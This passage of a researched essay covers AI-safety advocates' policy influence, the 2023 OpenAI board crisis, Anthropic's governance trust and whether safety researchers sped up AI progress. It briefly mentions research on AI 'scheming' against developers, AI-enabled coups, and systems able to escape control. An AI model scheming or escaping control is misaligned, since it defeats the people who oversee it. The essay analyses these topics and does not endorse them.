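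The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* comes closest to linking a fellow with a bill. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow while his office and Elizabeth Warren's were writing joint letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports, but so do people who only want to stop China's army from catching up. Banks's office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

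Some safety advocates complain that they are getting too little from Horizon. In the discussion *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, several of them report that many fellows don't treat extinction as a priority, and one thinks some are working against safety rules. Others had met fellows who did care. This is hearsay, but it fits Zwetsloot's account better than the idea that Horizon is a disciplined lobby. The scheme may matter more through the careers it starts, since every fellow who had finished when Founders Pledge wrote *Horizon Institute for Public Service* had stayed in policy or public service, according to that report.

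### Research institutes and the White House

The evidence of influence is better at RAND, a large American research institute. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion on policy training and research. It gave another $10.5 million on the same terms in October 2023, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. At the end of that month, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests.

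RAND had helped to write the order. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section with the reporting rules. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress a few weeks earlier. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny had claimed more at an internal meeting, where the Washington Examiner quotes him saying that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action".

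Cruz was hostile to RAND, and in his letter he also accused it of helping the government to censor Americans. The matching recommendations are weak evidence of influence, since other people may have made the same ones. But the drafts and Matheny's own remark show that RAND influenced the text, though not that the donors told it what to write. The White House was also free to reject what RAND wrote.

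The case of chip exports is less clear. Before he went to RAND, Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and then worked in the Biden White House. For *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), the Washington Examiner obtained records of him hiring Ben Buchanan from the centre, which had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper itself cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them.

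That caution addresses the suspicion that donors give orders, but donors can have influence without doing so. If a foundation funds a research centre whose staff share one view of a question, ministers looking for experts will find more people with that view, even if each expert is sincere and independent.

RAND's success was also fragile. A RAND paper from April 2024, mentioned in Cruz's letter, warned that a new president could overturn the executive order and advised Congress to consider permanent laws. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In Burja's terms, the safety community had borrowed its power from one administration and lost much of it when that administration left.

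### The British taskforce

In 2023 the British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce to test the most advanced AI models. The taskforce said in its first progress report that a neutral body had to do this because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) questioned the taskforce's neutrality. One of its two expert researchers, David Krueger, had personally received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Another member, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised the research centre Christiano founded, which the taskforce chose as a partner. The government department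 responsible did not answer Byline Times' questions about conflicts of interest.

Very few people in 2023 knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and most of them had links to the AI companies, Open Philanthropy or both, so a government that wanted such tests had few other people to turn to. It is less clear why the British government wanted these tests more than others. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reports that ministers dismissed eight experts whom they had once expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms. At the time, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was preparing a summit on AI safety. The timing suggests a change of priorities, but nobody has shown that safety advocates asked for the dismissals.

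### A closed circle

Christiano's career also illustrates Ngo's remark about elites with similar motives. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes his connections. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began as a project of his centre. He later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area live with, work with and date people from the same few organisations.

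Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces its ideas in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argued that its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might first read about extinction on a forum, then get advice from 80,000 Hours, cite a forecast made by forum members and win a prize that they judge. She would never have to persuade anyone who doubted the starting assumptions. Members then carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. The study describes how beliefs spread and gain authority, but it doesn't establish whether they are true.

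Transformer gives some reasons to think the isolation harms the research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover methods that already exist. A group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They argued that committed researchers in both fields could easily see what they hoped or feared to see. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, once asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary journals and conferences. One answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

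In the researchers' defence, peer review takes months in a field that changes weekly, and some overworked reviewers now hand the job to ChatGPT. Academics also marry one another. And because most academics dismissed AI safety as a fringe interest for years, the people working on it had to build their own institutions. But a legislator who wants a second opinion may get little more evidence from five experts who trained together and share a funder than from one.

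### The backlash

Ngo's list of society's defences includes criticism of billionaire funding, suspicion from journalists, attacks on companies that keep their models closed, and two groups of opponents who otherwise disagree about almost everything.

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's team on ethical AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, attacked the safety community in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that these ideologies drive the effort to build machines with general intelligence. In their view, this effort harms marginalised groups and centralises power, while talk of "safety" helps the people behind it evade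 accountability.

Their complaint about accountability is the kind Ngo predicts, but their main objection is to the goal of building such machines, and they would presumably hold it even if effective altruists had no money. An idea's origins are also poor evidence of whether it is true, and the label groups people who want to build general AI with people who want to ban it.

Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible. Their movement's name, "effective accelerationism", parodies effective altruism. Many of them defend open-source AI, whose developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run and change it. Ngo told readers of his post that safety advocates, by attacking open models, had helped turn anonymous Twitter accounts into a political force. Some readers thought a clash was inevitable because one side wanted to slow AI down and the other wanted to speed it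 up.

Companies had their own reasons to join in. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The companies argued that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China, and some lawmakers softened their warnings about AI as a result. Meta gives away the weights of many of its models and Nvidia sells chips, so both stood to lose from strict rules, no matter how the rules were proposed.

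Statements from the Trump administration support Ngo's second claim more strongly. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025), suggesting that it wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. The following month he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg 2025). By March 2026 he was saying that Anthropic might be acting from ideology and not to shut out competitors (MRC Free Speech America 2026). He still objected to the transfer of power to Washington, where companies would have to seek permission to release models or sell chips.

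The most damaging episode involved the armed forces. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would have his department label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In his statement, reproduced in the forum post *Department of War*, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to force the military into submission. The department's technology chief later complained that Claude came with its own "policy preference", according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*.

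That complaint is about who shapes the values of AI systems, and Ngo lists shaping them as power-seeking behaviour. But the dispute was over the terms on which a company would supply the military. The company's ties to effective altruism gave Hegseth an easy insult, though a company without those ties might have refused the same two uses.

Some accusations of foreign influence over AI policy seem to have needed little provocation. Late in 2024 Senator Ted Cruz suggested that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024). The centre had lobbied officials and helped to host a conference in San Francisco. In July 2026 six members of the House asked for an investigation of foreign influence over AI debates, with China in mind. Office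 of Rep. Lance Gooden's *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy* names no safety group, and mentions that Gooden had made a similar request about energy policy the year before.

### Objections to Ngo

Many readers first noticed that Ngo worked at OpenAI, and he added a disclosure after they complained. OpenAI was trying to build what it considered the most powerful technology in history, and much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to restrain companies like it. In the post he says that AI companies also seek power strongly, but that everyone already knows this. His job doesn't make his argument wrong, but it does make leaving the companies out of the comparison important, because a reader who compares the safety community only with other advocacy groups will misjudge who is strong. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit.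 Five technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro, which is about 26 times as much.

Others replied that every advocacy group seeks influence, and asked how Ngo knew that environmentalists or the Anti-Defamation League sought less. Ngo had compared AI safety only with most such groups, and had given reasons but no measurements. Some doubted that there was a single community to accuse. The head of the organisation that runs LessWrong pointed out that Coefficient Giving's main donors refuse to fund that organisation. Ngo answered that Baptists and Episcopalians also seem very different to each other, but much less different to an atheist.

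A more basic disagreement was about regulation. Ngo counts most proposals for safety rules as structurally power-seeking, since they would let safety experts decide which models people may release. One critic replied that people gain hardly any power by asking the government to act. Either can be right, depending on who would staff the regulator. A rule proposed by the circle that Transformer describes would give that circle considerable power if the regulator could hire only from it, but not if universities and rival schools of thought trained enough inspectors.

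A reader who reviewed *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* long after it appeared scored it zero for a different reason. The reviewer argued that American voters are so divided into two camps that any prominent issue becomes partisan unless the electoral system changes. On this view, advocates have to accept some polarisation, however cooperative they are, because they need prominence to get laws passed. A complaint by the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan gives this some support. Fortune (2025) reports him saying that the "EA" and AI safety lobby had long been allied with the left and was angry about its lost influence.

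But AI had not divided the parties neatly. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and Banks and Warren had worked together on chips. Polarisation did not seem automatic, since it came sooner over Biden's executive order than over exports to China. One plausible reason is that the order was one president's policy, while hawks in both parties had their own reasons to want the export limits.

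Ngo's remedies also carry risks. Informing the public makes AI more prominent, and one reader jokingly suggested that society would soon develop defences against people who focus on legitimacy too. Another thought the community should get better at winning power struggles, and it has since gained practice through rival super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections. Some of what Ngo asks for is easier than either. For example, a fellow in a senator's office can tell every visitor who pays her salary, and an institute that drafts rules for the White House can publish its drafts once the president has signed.

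## Why did the OpenAI board lose in November 2023?

A Horizon fellow or a RAND analyst can only advise the people who decide. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, two people with effective altruist ties sat on a board that could dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within five days he had his job back and three of the four directors who voted to remove him had lost their seats.

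### What the board controlled

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would build AI for the benefit of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computers it needed, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and staff could hold stakes with capped returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The directors owed their legal duty to the mission, not to investors, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive and remove or appoint directors without anyone else's consent. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

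By November 2023 the board had six directors. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, which he held until 2021. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year. McCauley had served on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity. Some commentators called the dismissal an effective altruist coup because of these ties, but D'Angelo and Sutskever had no comparable ties, and Toner and McCauley did not have a majority by themselves.

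Sutskever did much to start it. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from a lawsuit that Musk later brought, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He got that majority when several directors left. At the request of one or more of the three outside directors, he then wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

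Sutskever's relations with Toner don't suggest a disciplined faction. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

### Five days in November

Around midday on Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that evening.

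On Saturday the chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with wrongdoing, finances or safety, which left them even less sure of the reason. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that it would be consistent. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and recalled Toner as the most supportive, though he didn't know which side had approached the other. Practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. Meanwhile, Altman posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and dozens of employees reposted the message with a heart.

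Altman came to the office on Sunday with a visitor's badge to negotiate his return. The talks failed, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

In a letter published on Monday, staff demanded that the board reinstate Altman and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone. The first public counts were around 500 signatures, and the total soon passed 700 out of about 770 employees. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

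Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. The old directors won some concessions from Altman, who did not get his board seat back at first and accepted an outside investigation.

The participants did not always know who was winning. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) describes texts in which Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

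### What the directors held against Altman

In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner gave some of the examples missing from the board's announcement. She said that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. In testimony shown at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

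An outside law firm, WilmerHale, investigated the dismissal, and OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board chose the investigators and did not release the full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. Still, Toner's account also centres on trust and oversight, so the popular story of a fight between safety and speed is too simple.

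### Power as expectation

Ngo's *Power Lies Trembling* (2025), a review of three books, does not discuss OpenAI, but it offers a way to understand how a board with full legal authority could lose. It begins with the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who spent a year in Ghana interviewing people on both sides of the country's many coup attempts.

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, while some scholars treat it as an election, which the more popular side wins, and others as a battle, which goes to whoever seizes the key targets. In Singh's account, officers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess which side the others will support. A hated ruler can survive because everyone expects everyone else to obey him. Plotters seize radio stations to announce that they have already won, and the announcement can work even if nobody believes it, provided that each officer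 thinks others might. Singh calls this "making a fact". In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, who researches how AI could help people seize power, also treats creating shared expectations as the core of Singh's account.

OpenAI's directors were using a lawful power, but they made a mistake similar to that of the Soviet coup plotters in 1991. The plotters held most of the senior posts in government and had overwhelming force, but they let Boris Yeltsin reach the Russian parliament, where he made speeches while his allies spread rumours that the coup was failing. The plotters hesitated, lost confidence and gave up. OpenAI's directors announced their decision and then said almost nothing, while Altman's supporters posted heart emojis online and could see how many others agreed with them.

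Sociologists describe this kind of process with threshold models. Mark Granovetter's example, from 1978, is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins. Let F(r) be the number of people whose threshold is r or lower. If r people are rioting now, F(r) will be rioting next, and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, so F(0) = 1. That brings in the person with threshold 1, so F(1) = 2, and then F(2) = 3. Each person who joins brings in the next, until F(99) = 100 and everyone is rioting.

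If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still starts, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so F(1) = 1 and the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. A reporter would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as a troublemaker among peaceful citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical.

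For a larger group, one can graph how the share of people willing to act depends on the share already acting. Ngo gives the example of a town where 35% of people wear face masks, and seeing that many masks would lead about 50% to wear one. Mask-wearing then rises until the two shares match. He suggests that in a coup, the pressure to join the winners is so strong that the only stable outcomes are near-unanimous support for one side or the other. A small push can therefore decide the outcome if it comes near the tipping point, but not otherwise.

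The staff letter fits this pattern. Murati's name came first, followed by other senior executives, so a junior engineer with a fairly high threshold could sign knowing that senior people already had. The rising public count then gave more cautious colleagues a reason to join. Murati had also supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. If she had explained on Friday why she thought the board was right, she might have been the person whose higher threshold kept others from joining. That is speculation, since nobody measured anyone's threshold.

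The count is also a less reliable measure of staff opinion than it seems. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for hiding one's real view to fit in with others. He cites a study from the 1970s in which 18% of white Americans favoured racial segregation but 47% believed that most did. People who misjudge one another like this can keep up an arrangement that few want, then abandon it suddenly when they learn what the others really think. At OpenAI, an employee who refused to sign risked being one of a few dozen known dissenters if Altman returned. According to Fortune, Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, so at least one person signed more out of fear of a collapse than confidence in Altman. A secret ballot would have been a better test of what staff wanted.

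The model has limits, and Ngo lists several of them himself. It allows people only two choices, although most officers in a coup, like many employees in a crisis, would rather stay out of it. It also gives everyone's example equal weight, although Murati's choice surely influenced more people than a new recruit's. And because nobody can see the thresholds beforehand, someone can find a set that fits any outcome afterwards. The model explains how opinion could become so lopsided so fast, but not why it shifted towards Altman.

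### Why staff and investors backed Altman

In his deposition, Sutskever came close to calling the directors politically naive. He said they rushed because they were inexperienced in board matters, and that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". The directors appointed Murati without making sure she would defend the decision, and gave Nadella no time to get used to it. They also had not prepared their case. The memo named several people for the directors to consider interviewing, but Sutskever did not speak to them and knew of no director who had. He had accepted Murati's secondhand stories about Altman's earlier career, and he now says such stories should prompt further investigation.

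But the directors had a reason for secrecy. Anyone they consulted might have told Altman, who could then have organised against them. Ngo describes Ghanaian generals who faced the same difficulty in 1978. Nearly all of them wanted to remove President Acheampong, but a meeting without him would have looked suspicious. Then Acheampong sent one of them a letter criticising the command structure. This gave them a pretext to meet, and they forced him out. OpenAI's directors managed to meet in secret but had no plan for the hours after the vote, when secrecy was no longer useful and they needed allies quickly.

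Legal caution may explain some of the directors' silence. A company that publicly calls a departing executive a liar risks a lawsuit, and the directors' main witness still worked at OpenAI and had not agreed to be named. But Toner later gave specific examples in public, which suggests that the board could legally have said more. The directors could at least have told staff what kind of conduct concerned them and promised an independent inquiry. Shear, whom they had just appointed, wrote on his first day that they had handled the communications very badly.

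The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's value early that year. The sale would fail if the company collapsed. The sums have since grown. The researcher Joshua Achiam acknowledged at the 2026 trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026), and Sutskever put his own at about $7 billion (ABC7 News).

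Money can't be the whole explanation. Sutskever had a large stake and voted for the dismissal anyway, and he testified that he had not been worried about losing it. The share sale made employees care more about the company's survival, but which side an employee should take to protect her shares depended on what she expected her colleagues to do. If she expected them to accept the new chief executive, she would have done best to keep quiet and let the sale go ahead.

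Microsoft changed those expectations. It supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its technology, so Altman's team could have continued much the same work at Microsoft. Suppose an employee values her job and shares at 10 if OpenAI survives and 0 if it collapses, and values an ordinary job elsewhere at 4. If *q* is the probability of collapse, staying is worth 10(1 − *q*), so she leaves if *q* is above 0.6. If Microsoft offers to match her pay and keep her team together, and she values that at 8, she leaves if *q* is above 0.2. She now needs far less evidence that others are leaving, even though her opinion of Altman hasn't changed.

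Microsoft did not create the revolt, which began before it made its offer. But without the offer, 700 people would have been threatening to leave for different companies, and many might have doubted that their colleagues would do it. Nadella told interviewers that Microsoft could carry on even if OpenAI disappeared. At the trial he called the original investment a "calculated risk", according to RTÉ.

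Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff is probably the best single explanation of why the directors had so little bargaining power by Monday, though their own mistakes explain why nobody with influence was defending them. More politically skilled directors might have kept Murati's support, and perhaps that of enough senior researchers to make the letter look partisan. But Microsoft, OpenAI's supplier, could still have hired the whole staff, and a few days of skilful persuasion probably could not have changed that.

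### What became of the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have given up control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that October.

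The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The new company dropped the old cap on investors' returns. The Foundation can still appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general required the directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release.

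On paper, the nonprofit kept the kind of power the old board had used. But almost the same people sit on the Foundation's board and the company's, and Taylor chairs both, as ABC7 News notes. A director who wanted the Foundation to overrule the company would mostly be asking colleagues to reverse decisions they had made as company directors. The events of 2023 also changed expectations. If a future board dismissed the chief executive, employees would remember that the staff won last time and would expect their colleagues to remember it too.

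Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, asked a federal court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman. He also wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI replied that he was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that in May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The ruling left the new structure in place, but it settled a dispute with one early donor and is not evidence that the Foundation would ever use its powers against OpenAI's management.

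### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and chose a different design. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors through a special class of shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors the trust could elect was to grow in stages.

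The trust also has a connection to effective altruism through its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell. The other trustees in October 2026 were the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was vacant.

Toner says that OpenAI's board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Anthropic's trust could avoid that problem, because it must receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on LessWrong. The trustees also don't run the company. To dismiss the chief executive, they would have to act through the directors they had chosen, who would presumably hear management's side first.

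But the trust's majority is thin. It fills four of the seven board seats, and by late October one of those four was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by others. Under the rules in force before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Loops also complained that the trust agreement was secret and presumed that the agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

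The listing brought further complications. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on the remaining directors and on shareholder proposals generally. Once most of the founders and their special shares are gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. These rules protect Anthropic from impatient investors much more than they protect the trust from the founders.

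According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats, or its decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If it does, the company's employees vote on the matter. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the committee. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven board seats without risking a staff vote. In a serious dispute with the founders, it might need the support of employees who own shares in the company and work for the people it wants to overrule.

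## Did safety researchers change the AI companies they joined, or were they changed?

Researchers influence an AI company every day, while its directors and trustees can overrule it only at rare moments. People worried about AI have worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic from the start, many of them hoping to make the technology safer from inside. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, now thinks these employees mostly helped the companies move faster. He argued this in a series of posts in 2026, chiefly in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*.

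According to Ngo, the alignment field planned to advance alignment research faster than capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems able to do more. He says it then did the reverse by building much of the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He isn't sure that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that never holds them to account.

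Ngo calls this "pessimization", the opposite of optimization. In an earlier essay he described three forms. An enemy may set out to harm what you value. Your own efforts may give other people the ideas or tools to work against you, as when warnings about powerful AI inspired people to found companies to build it. Or a group may sabotage its own cause, perhaps because its members would lose status if the problem went away. His history of the AI companies is mostly about people whose efforts backfired, though he also accuses some of them of lying.

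### How a safety argument can justify speed

Ngo thinks the trouble began with the habit of judging research by its expected effect on the world. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which their favourite project helps.

His main example is the "overhang" argument that it is safer to make some AI progress now. If researchers hold back while chips keep improving, somebody may later find the right method and immediately run it on an enormous amount of hardware, making AI improve very suddenly.

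Suppose AI must pass through a dangerous stage, when systems are nearly strong enough to escape control and researchers can learn the most from them. If nobody hurries, the stage begins in six years and lasts six months. If researchers push ahead now, it begins in two years, when there is less hardware, and lasts twelve months. Pushing ahead gives up 48 months of ordinary preparation and gains six months of study at the most useful time. That is worthwhile only if each of those six months is worth more than eight ordinary ones.

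That could be true, but the calculation depends on the push not affecting the supply of hardware. ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into AI. If a boom like that also makes the chips arrive sooner, the dangerous stage might begin in two years and still last only six months, and the push would have brought it four years closer with no benefit. Ngo adds that safety researchers found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would slow progress later. One commenter on his post defended the original argument, since AI that arrives sooner will have less hardware to run on at each stage, but granted that impressive demonstrations might attract enough investment to undo the benefit.

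A flexible argument does more damage when the people who accept it also benefit from it. Ngo thinks many researchers, including himself, shied away from contradicting powerful people. He once downvoted a LessWrong post about the field's silence on AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He also believed Altman's claim that faster research would reduce the overhang, until he heard that Altman planned to raise huge sums for new chip factories.

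Bad arguments then survived because members of the community assumed good faith, as Alexander's mistake theorists do, and rarely criticised influential people in public. Nobody established who was reasoning badly or lying. Ngo describes a chain of justifications at OpenAI. Christiano began with theory about the hardest part of alignment, then moved to engineering that he hoped would lead back to the theory. Amodei then built larger models, partly on the grounds that they would help the engineering. Each step sounded reasonable given the one before it, but hardly anyone asked in public whether the larger models still served the original purpose.

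### The evidence from three companies

Much of what happened at OpenAI is documented. Christiano, Amodei and two colleagues, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. They saw it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, which follows instructions, and reported that its raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. The journalist Karen Hao quotes Amodei as saying in 2019 that he wanted a language model good enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

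Ngo's account of WebGPT, the browsing model that came before ChatGPT, relies on memory. He recalls John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, presenting it as alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Another OpenAI researcher supported Ngo's recollection in the comments, writing that he also remembered the honesty argument and had told everyone involved that it was a poor one.

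Safety donors had also helped fund OpenAI. Ngo points out that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant looked like 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI's backers had pledged. But by one press estimate OpenAI received only $133 million in donations, which would make the grant more than a fifth of the total.

Some details of Ngo's account are disputed. Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success, because training on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect, and he told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. The InstructGPT comparison may overstate RLHF's benefit, since OpenAI had trained the model to please its raters, and Ngo conceded that a fair figure might be much lower. Ngo also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size, after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed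 it for about six months.

Ngo's account of DeepMind draws on *The Infinity Machine*, by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. According to Mallaby, the company paid little attention to language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI and warned colleagues that they were falling behind. Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

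Ngo also remembers colleagues arguing that language models were a safer route to general AI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. He thinks they can't have been sincere, because they then applied reinforcement learning to the language models. That doesn't follow, because someone could reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error in a simulated world, and be much less afraid of a language model that gets a little of this training at the end.

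There is some evidence that safety-minded employees changed DeepMind's behaviour, though it rests on the memory of one former member of its communications and policy staff. When this person joined in 2018, the company steered researchers who were asked about extinction towards calling it science-fiction alarmism. The resistance to discussing it came from middle managers, not senior leaders. After staff lobbied for months, DeepMind discouraged such talk less and let its safety team publish more.

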